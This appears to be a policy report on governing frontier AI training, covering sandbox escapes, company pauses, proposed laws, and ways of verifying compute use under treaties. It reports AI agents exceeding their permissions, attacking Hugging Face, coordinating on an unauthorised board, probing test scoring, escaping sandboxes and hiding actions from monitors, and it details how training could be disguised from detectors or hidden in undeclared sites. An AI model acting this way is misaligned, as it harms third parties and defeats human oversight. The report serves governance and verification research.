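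Reinforcement learning carries a different risk from pre-training, in which a model only predicts text. During reinforcement learning, developers let the model write and run code, use tools and sometimes work alongside copies of itself. It can therefore do harm while still in training, long before a regulator that waits for the release would examine it. The developer has to contain the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, as well as evaluate it.

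One way to govern this stage is to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applies the idea to training. A safety case for a reinforcement learning run would have to show, for instance, that the model cannot leave its sandbox, or that monitors would catch it in time if it did. A regulator could refuse to let the run start until an outsider had tried to refute the argument.

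The next stage is internal use, when the company's own staff use the model, often to build its successor. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer's framework to explain how the developer decides "whether to internally utilize such model" and whether to release it. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

Release is the traditional point for regulation and the easiest to observe. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have made developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would also have had to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Testing before release would keep an unsafe model from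 customers, but it would do nothing about one that escaped during training.

A law's deadlines can also leave a stage of training uncovered. The July FRONTIER Act gives a newly qualifying developer 90 days to publish its framework. With 30,000 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 96 days, so the developer could have nearly finished training before it had to explain how it would manage the risks.

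### The July attack and OpenAI's pauses

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is a model that uses tools to work towards a goal.) OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

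OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. The pause covered two weeks of the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, until 28 August.

The second pause began about three weeks later, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes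 in OpenAI's own services, which let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet.

One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that Brotli's developers had fixed the flaw in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. A company with up-to-date software could therefore still have had the flaw in its sandbox.

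OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days, and disclosed this on 23 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a narrower claim than saying no route exists. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The review found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

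The September exercise is stronger evidence for a safety case than a written assurance, because OpenAI attacked its own defences and repaired what failed. But OpenAI also chose the test, judged the result and decided to restart.

### Anthropic's delays

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that a company that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. But the policy also means that Anthropic would keep going in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

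Anthropic has since gone further than this commitment required. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations. A month later it said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

In November, Anthropic acted without an incident prompting it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait longer if its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is not satisfied with progress on safety by then. Anthropic says the delay let it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. It has also held back full internal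 use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks later; 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, August | Followed break-ins during evaluations | Riskier training environments, external hacking evaluations | Several weeks later for the environments |
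| OpenAI, September | Research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and use with tools of the most capable models | 1 October, after tests and repairs |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pre-training of the next model, general release of new ones | Pre-training in January at the earliest |

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days.

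A fixed wait slows development proportionally more when development is faster. If a new generation of models takes six months, a 14-day wait lengthens that cycle by about 8 per cent and a 90-day wait by about half. If AI help reduced the cycle to one month, 14 days would add nearly half, and 90 days would make it four times as long. The wait would therefore have the most effect if progress began to accelerate out of control, which is what Amodei fears. Researchers could still use the previous model during the wait, so the actual slowdown would be smaller. Someone would also have to check that nobody in the company was using the new one.

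### Evaluators inside the company

In September Amodei called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to accepting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

Evaluators of this kind can see things that a regulator cannot learn from a FLOP count or a published framework, such as which safeguards staff have switched off to meet a deadline. They could also confirm that problems had been fixed, which METR and Redwood had not done at OpenAI. But they have no power to stop a training run, and the company that invites them can choose who comes and what they see, and can end the arrangement.

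Under Trahan's November outline, assessors would work on site with access to internal models and staff. Developers would choose their own assessors at first, subject to independence rules, and Commerce would assign them once enough assessors were licensed. Assigned assessors would have less reason to please the company they examine, but Commerce would need enough people who understand frontier training and do not depend on the few companies that do it.

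Anthropic's draft bill would give registered evaluators 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a report that met the deadline could have arrived after the attack ended. For an attack that fast, the developer's own monitoring and ability to shut agents down are more useful than a regulator.

### Who could order a halt

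The competing proposals differ most over when a government could stop a developer that wanted to continue. The July FRONTIER Act would allow emergency suspension or restriction orders, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Under the November outline, assessors could recommend fixes, and if the problem persisted, Commerce could order the company to act after notice and a hearing. The outline would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, which would extend federal oversight to internal use.

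Anthropic's draft would make it harder to halt a model. According to the law firm Baker Botts, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The firm notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused that much harm. The test concerns future harm, but a government lawyer would still struggle to prove from a small escape that a large one was likely.

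Requiring a judge's approval protects a company from an official who wants to punish it or favour a rival. Getting that approval takes time, though, and the company would hold most of the evidence. The provision covers a model's release or use, so it is doubtful whether a judge could stop a pre-training run before there was a model to examine.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists what he wants from Congress: risk assessments before training and internal use, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. He rejects a complete pause because he thinks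 authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Anthropic sells the models these rules would cover and went public less than two weeks before he published the proposal, so it has a large financial interest in rules that allow development to continue.

Some safety experts and legislators think the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently. If a model can deceive its testers, a system of tests and approvals may pass the models it is meant to stop. A ban would not depend on those tests, but officials would still need to recognise a forbidden model before its training finished. They would have little evidence except the planned compute, the developer's intentions and the abilities of the last checkpoint.

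## Verifying what a training run did

An inspector has to establish that a training run followed a rule while learning almost nothing else about the run. A regulator that doubted a developer's reported FLOP count could verify it by taking copies of the training data, code and weights, but developers would resist because a leak would give the model to a competitor or a foreign state. Rival governments would trust each other with such copies even less.

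### Fingerprints and transcripts

Much of the later work builds on a protocol from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model of the time. The protocol depends on hashes. A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short string, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same string. A developer that hands over a hash reveals nothing useful about the file, but cannot later swap the file for another. The protocol has six steps:

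1. At random moments, firmware pauses a chip and copies the part of the weights in its memory to the developer's own storage. It records the hash of this copy where the developer cannot alter it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, made up of the training data in order, the settings and the checkpoints. It gives the inspector only hashes of these.
3. The inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the logged hashes.
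4. For each logged hash, the developer must name the transcript of the run that produced those weights.
5. Both sides load parts of the transcript onto a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both have vetted and that has no outside connection. They restart training from one checkpoint, use the data listed in the transcript, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.
6. If the results match, a program on the same cluster checks the transcript against the rule, for example a limit on total compute, and reports only whether the run complied.

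The hash has to be logged at a random time because a developer that knew when to expect it could load fake weights just before. The logged hash also makes it hard to invent a harmless run afterwards, since the invented run would have to produce, at some point, exactly the numbers that were in the chip's memory.

A developer might still report one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from random weights. Shavit would require the starting weights to come from a known random-number generator, so that the inspector can regenerate them. He also suggests that the developer commit to the order of its data before training, so that it can't construct data later to fit a false report. Committing to data in advance doesn't obviously work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training data by attempting tasks. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning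 far more than they did in 2023.

### How many checks are enough

Replaying a whole run would cost as much as the run, so the inspector replays a sample. If a fraction f of the logged segments breaks the rule, each random pick has a chance of 1 − f of being clean, and the chance that n picks miss every violation is

P = (1 − f)^n

Divide the 104-day example run into about 2,500 segments of an hour each, and suppose the developer used forbidden data in 25 of them, so that f = 0.01. With 300 replays,

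P = 0.99^300 = 0.049

and the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of catching the violation. Each replay takes 10,000 chip-hours, or $20,000, so 300 of them cost $6 million, which is 12 per cent of the original run. Shorter segments are cheaper to replay, and the number of replays depends only on the fraction that breaks the rule. With ten-minute segments, 300 replays cost $1 million. But the developer must then store about 15,000 checkpoints, and their weights alone take up 12 million GB.

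Sampling is bad at catching brief violations. If the developer used forbidden data for one hour, 300 replays would miss it 89 per cent of the time. A developer could hardly exceed a limit on total compute in that time, but could easily train a model on a small collection of texts about pathogens.

Shavit applies similar reasoning to chip inspections. He assumes a world with ten million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a goal of detecting any run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days with 90 per cent probability. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

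### Proof of training data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for a check that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. They found that a model briefly does better on text it has just trained on. They measured this by subtracting the model's error on a given passage from its average error on unseen text. In GPT-2 and in Pythia models of 70 million and one billion parameters, the difference was largest at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained the passage, and then faded. If a developer claims to have trained on a passage but skipped it, this peak is missing. By testing a small sample of passages, the inspector can estimate the most data the developer could have skipped.

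These checks added as little as 1.3 per cent to the compute of the original run. Together with some replay and a fixed data order, they caught every attack then published against earlier protocols of this kind. Choi and colleagues call their methods heuristics and do not claim proof. The billion-parameter Pythia model is 400 times smaller than the example model, but the effect was clearer in it than in the 70-million-parameter model, which is encouraging for larger models. The inspector can use the jump to check only data on the developer's list, and needs replay to catch anything the developer left off. The inspector must also see the data and the weights, so the method alone does not solve the problem of secrecy.

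### Arithmetic that does not repeat

Replay is difficult because GPUs often give different answers for the same calculation. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. At 32-bit precision, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the computer subtracts before adding 1, it gets 1. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and different models of GPU add the pieces in different orders. The differences grow over many training steps, so two runs that correctly follow the same procedure end with different weights.

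The inspector therefore has to accept any result within a tolerance. Honest developers fail if the tolerance is too tight, and dishonest ones have room to cheat if it is too loose. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the developer logs which way it rounded each result that was close to the boundary between two values. An inspector with another type of GPU copies those choices and gets identical numbers.

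In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how Nvidia's chips round numbers and in what order they add them, which let them reproduce matrix multiplications from three GPU generations exactly on an ordinary processor. Matrix multiplication is most of the arithmetic in training, but an ordinary processor is far slower than a GPU, so the method suits spot checks better than checks of hour-long training segments.

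An inspector can also replay only part of the model's training. The method in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) loads a few layers and a few training steps into a secure enclave, checks the hashes of all inputs, and checks that the outputs match within a tolerance. The developer's secrets are then only as safe as the enclave, and people with physical access have broken into enclaves. A cryptographic proof of the whole run would need neither a tolerance nor an enclave, but according to *OVIG* (2026), such proofs still take too much computation for routine use in training large models.

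### Telling training from other work

Replay confirms the work that a developer declared. The developer may also have run an undeclared job on the same chips, so the inspector needs separate evidence of what the chips were doing. Workload classification tries to distinguish training from inference and other computing by physical effects such as power use and network traffic. Ansari cites 95 per cent accuracy in identifying AI training across ten types of model, but noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested classifiers on operators who disguise their work.

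In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Across nine types of GPU, it correctly distinguished training from other work 98.2 per cent of the time. They then invented 20 families of methods for disguising training and tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others. It detected most of them well, but its detection rate fell below 90 per cent for five families and to 43 per cent for the hardest, which they had designed by studying the classifier.

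The classifier also flagged about 3 per cent of non-training work as training. On 10,000 chips that all run inference, it would raise about 300 false alarms at any one time. Its readings come through software that the owner of the chips controls, so a cloud company can use the method on its customers, but a regulator checking the cloud company would need readings that the company cannot fake.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200, so their measurements did not rely on the owner's software. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on language models it had not been trained on. It detected three of four unfamiliar disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. It missed the fourth more often, until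 they added a rule that detects the brief dip in power when a chip updates the weights. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. This would lengthen the example run from 104 days to between 145 and 340, giving an inspector more time and making cheating more expensive.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the detector learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else, so the inspector doesn't have to guess how an operator might disguise training. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. However, if the operator secretly trains while the inspector is recording the permitted work, the detector can learn to accept training and give no sign that anything is wrong.

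Kimpson got one false alarm in 8.8 hours with a single GPU and a small model. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips raised alarms at the same time, since a large hidden run needs many chips.

### Power meters and network taps

A probe on every chip would be expensive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) predicts that the meters inspectors could realistically add to existing buildings would measure the power draw of a whole rack or facility about ten times a second. The regular rhythm of training steps is still visible at that level, but it is harder to distinguish from the building's other power use.

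Power use is also a poor measure of how much computing took place. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the voltage and even the values that the chip multiplies, and the operator controls all of these. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the effect on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. They calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a perfect meter could not rule out, as a share of what the machine could do in the declared format:

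| What the inspector has | Hidden work the meter cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| Power readings only, worst case | 116 per cent |
| Power readings only, a schedule built to hide work | At least 41 per cent |
| Power readings, replay of the declared work and the tightest restrictions | 5.9 per cent |

The first figure exceeds 100 per cent because hidden work can use a simpler number format that runs faster. Even the last figure, 5.9 per cent, is a lot of computation on a big cluster. At peak speed the example cluster could do 9 × 10^25 operations in 104 days, and 5.9 per cent of that is about 5 × 10^24.

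*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a network tap on every data link between a data centre and the outside world. The tap hashes all traffic, while the operator stores the traffic itself. An inspector later picks hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data for replay in a secure facility. By the sampling formula, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that misreports one record in a thousand. The tap also rewrites unused fields in the data packets and evens out their timing, because an operator could hide messages in either.

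Glass splitters in the optical fibre let each rival check what the other's equipment does, so the two would not have to agree on a trusted chip. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would keep the result of a hidden training run from leaving over the network, but it would not stop the run itself. Since the example model fits on one hard drive, guards would also have to search everyone who leaves the building.

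### Six layers

Each of these methods has a weakness that a determined state might exploit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines six layers of evidence. Under this plan, any one layer could verify compliance alone if fully developed, so the agreement would survive the failure of one.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Readiness |
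|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What each chip ran | States may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing | Some versions are common, but hard problems remain |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs development and testing |
| Power and other sensors, with replay | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs new sensors and trusted clusters | Needs development and testing |
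| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Accomplices may be few and loyal | Ready to use |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Staff may lie convincingly | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | Other states cannot easily check the evidence | Already in use |

If each of the six layers had only an even chance of catching a violation, and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. But some would tend to fail together. A government that threatens engineers' families could silence both whistleblowers and interviewees, and taps and sensors both depend on trusted clusters to analyse what they record.

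Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend mainly on people, including on-site inspectors.

### A draft agreement between rivals

In 2025 an interviewer asked US Vice President J. D. Vance about pausing dangerous AI development. He said he did not know, partly because China might not pause. An agreement would have to remove each country's doubt that the other would pause.

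Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers it likely that AI much smarter than people would cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. They concede that the political will does not yet exist. Its thresholds are far lower than those in current law:

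| Rule | Threshold | Consequence | When the example run crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement, lower threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | After 42 minutes |
| Draft agreement, upper threshold | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition | On day 3 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice, tests and safeguards | On day 29 |
| California, New York and the FRONTIER Act | 10^26 FLOP | Safety framework and reports | Never |

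The upper threshold would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025 that each used four or five times as much compute, according to estimates cited by Scher and colleagues. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same compute.

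To enforce the thresholds, the draft bans any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s each, 16 H100s would need 18 days to reach the lower threshold and almost five years to reach the upper one. So their owner could pass the lower threshold without the required approval, but could hardly complete a run large enough to be prohibited.

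Inspectors in the monitored facilities would at first have constant physical access to the chips. Once engineers had developed tamper-resistant functions for the chips, these would take over some of the inspectors' work. Koopmanschap and Barten point to an article in the draft that requires chips to stay switched off, and to be checked continuously, wherever verification cannot give enough assurance. This makes the agreement workable before the technology is ready, but it leaves some hardware idle.

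The low threshold makes permanent inspectors hard to avoid. Shavit's scheme needs more random chip inspections when there are more chips or the threshold is lower. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, twice the number he assumed, and the upper threshold is a tenth of the run he wanted to detect. If his other assumptions held, the scheme would need roughly 4,600 inspectors instead of 232. Power meters alone would not be enough, because even in the best case above, a hidden run could be five times the limit. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors and only three include replay of declared work.

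The draft also restricts research on algorithms, because that research might make the compute limits obsolete. Power meters and taps can't detect such research, so verification would depend on interviews and whistleblowers. Scientists might be reluctant to report colleagues for work that was legal a year earlier.

None of these checks covers a data centre that a state never declared.

### Secrecy and sovereignty

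Developers fear that inspection will leak their secrets. Shavit proposes keeping the data on an isolated cluster and showing inspectors only hashes and verdicts. Owners could also remove the storage from selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site, which would keep foreign inspectors out of the data centre. But both sides still have to trust the isolated cluster, and building one that the American and Chinese governments both accept may be as hard as any problem the protocol solves.

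A less obvious risk is that sensors could leak secrets about the models they monitor. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that recovered the structure of neural networks, and even their weights, from physical emissions. An American inspector could therefore use a probe on a Chinese chip for espionage. Sampling less often offers a partial remedy, since Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the sampling rate to 1/256 of the original. A coarser signal should reveal less, though someone would have to measure how much less. Baker and colleagues want states to vet every tap and sensor thoroughly and restrict what it can record.

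Governments may object more strongly to foreign inspectors in data centers that also serve their armed forces. Supporters of inspections reply that Russia let American inspectors examine randomly chosen missiles under the START treaties because it gained the same assurance about American missiles. But missiles are easier to verify, because an inspector can simply count them. Counting chips doesn't show whether they are running a hospital's software or training a forbidden model.

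Shavit would let owners exempt some chips from monitoring and extend monitoring over time. That might persuade a reluctant state to sign, but it fits badly with a strict limit, because an exempt military cluster the size of the one in the example would exceed the draft's upper threshold in three days.

China would need a reason to accept inspection, and Shavit suggests that access to more American chips could be one. The United States restricts chip exports partly because it cannot see what buyers do with them, so reliable verification might lead it to allow more sales. The United States would then give up some of its technological lead in exchange for knowledge of how China uses the chips. Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among the drawbacks of their own plan, along with leaks, forgone benefits of AI and some risk of authoritarian abuse.

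Countries other than the United States and China have a further complaint, because the draft gives control to an executive council that starts with only those two members and allows sanctions against states that stay out of the agreement. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that the two countries already dominate AI and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They would let other powerful states join the council and give member states access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. But a country such as India or France would still have to open its data centres under rules it initially had no vote on.

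## Undeclared computing capacity and falling compute requirements

Replay, power meters and network taps only work on chips that an inspector knows about, so a state could avoid all three by keeping 10,000 chips in an undeclared building.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks. Inspectors must stop monitored facilities from breaking the rules, make sure that newly made chips go into monitored facilities, and find existing chips elsewhere. The eight proposals they compare concentrate on the monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first at finding hidden chips.

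Their reason is that the other two tasks have a drastic fallback. If monitoring fails, the authorities can cut the power to a known facility, and if tracking fails, they can halt production at the few plants that make AI chips. Both measures work whether the limit is 10^25 FLOP or 10^23, although a lower limit takes more work to enforce because more people can break it. But the authorities can't cut the power to a facility they haven't found. As the limit falls, the facilities they need to find also get smaller, employ fewer people and look more like the buildings around them.

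Tracking new chips would narrow inspectors' search to chips that existed when the agreement began. A hidden stock of these chips could not grow, but its owner could still train better models on it every year as training methods improved.

### What a search can find

Sales records and company documents show who owns most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace most of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose because a million chips would be a hundred times the size of the cluster in the example run.

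Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located data centres that hold about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, though it looked only for large sites. Its *Methodology* lists satellite images, permits and company statements as its most useful sources, but a state hiding a data centre would not publish permits or statements.

From above, a data centre's most distinctive feature is its cooling equipment, which becomes more ordinary as the site shrinks:

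| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very, on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same equipment |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small packaged units on a 12-metre container | 43 per cent of US commercial buildings have similar units |

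The claim that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW rests on one small open study, Joshua Clymer's test of an image classifier. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the study provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study shows detection is possible at 10 MW but does not establish the smallest detectable site. Intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers.

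A real search may also do worse than the classifier, because recognising a data centre in a photograph is easier than finding one in a whole country. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as warning that there are many data centres below 100 MW, which are less likely to be reported and could together provide a significant amount of AI compute. Infrared images may help, because a working data centre stays at nearly the same temperature all day, according to Scher and Thiergart. But they doubt that satellites can tell an AI data centre from any other kind.

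Electricity records provide a separate way to look for undeclared data centres. A site with 10,000 chips draws a steady 10 MW day and night, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of only 335 to 1,325 data centres above that level worldwide. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, so the records would identify possible sites without confirming which ones hold AI chips. An owner could also keep a site out of these records by generating its own electricity.

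### Hiding a large cluster on purpose

These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide computing capacity. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines one of the more unusual ways to hide computing capacity, which is to put it on the seabed. It estimates that an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 sealed pods, spread over roughly two to nine hectares. Cables could power the cluster and seawater could cool it. In most coastal waters, the current would disperse the heat before a satellite could detect it. An underwater microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 km to pick up the cluster's sound, which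 usually means inside the suspected state's territorial waters, and the hum of the transformers resembles that of a wind farm or a ship.

Repairs are the main obstacle to hiding a computing cluster offshore. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have about 47 a day, and many common faults require a technician to unplug a part or clean a cable. The owner would have to install a great deal of spare equipment or keep sending ships. Construction would also be conspicuous, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a cluster needs.

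Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where trucks and technicians attract no attention. Satellites are least useful against the ordinary building. Baker and colleagues suggest asking the suppliers of other specialised data-centre components, and they argue that whistleblowers and records of each chip's custody could expose a project even if it were split among small sites. Whistleblowing depends on people inside the cheating state, and the custody records must have begun before the chips disappeared.

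### What a hidden cluster could train

At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip, a site with 10,000 chips, which satellites can barely detect, could reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. In the same time, a site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for prohibition in the draft agreement between the United States and China. The smaller site could reach 10^25 FLOP in 289 days.

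The compute that a given ability requires also falls as researchers find better designs and training methods. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, a capability that costs C₀ today will cost

C = C₀ / g^t

after t years. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, the result depends heavily on g:

| g | Compute needed after three years | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Years until 16 chips could do it in 29 days |
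|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1,250 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 370 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 46 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 10^22 | 10 | 2.8 |

The draft agreement lets people own up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, so the last column gives the time until an unmonitored owner could train the model in a month. Satellites would become unreliable much earlier. At g = 3, the cluster needed for a 29-day run shrinks from 10,000 chips to 1,000 in about two years.

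Chips also get cheaper. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses an estimate that the computing speed a dollar buys grows 1.37-fold a year. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at two dollars per chip-hour. If rental prices fell at the rate this estimate implies, and the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year (g = 3), the same capability would cost about $200,000 three years later.

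### How fast the requirement falls

Nobody knows g precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a study from 2024, and Rahman uses 3 for pre-training. Across the report's range, the requirement falls by a factor of 8 to 216 over three years.

More direct measurements vary even more widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier model's capabilities with less compute than any previous model had needed. The implied reductions in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because it found so few suitable models.

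*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reasons to distrust any single rate of progress. Earlier work estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, an average of 2.7-fold a year. The paper adds up the effects of individual improvements at 2023 compute budgets and accounts for a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 72 per cent of this gain came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer. Progress that depends on a few large changes could stall for years and then jump. The gain also depends on the scale of training, so a rate measured on large runs may not apply to a small hidden cluster.

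Estimates of g mostly concern general language ability. Regulators care about particular abilities, such as finding security flaws, and the compute needed for these may fall at a different rate. Once a stronger model exists for a developer to copy, distillation can produce some of these abilities with far less compute.

A government that wanted to reduce g would have to restrict research on algorithms as well as hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 possible ways to check such a restriction, some of them aimed at covert projects. Checking would still be difficult, because a researcher can test many ideas on a few chips.

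### Training over the internet

A developer could also avoid building a detectable data centre by spreading one training run over many small sites. Home internet connections are far too slow for ordinary training, in which chips exchange gradients after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over home connections would take 5,000 years.

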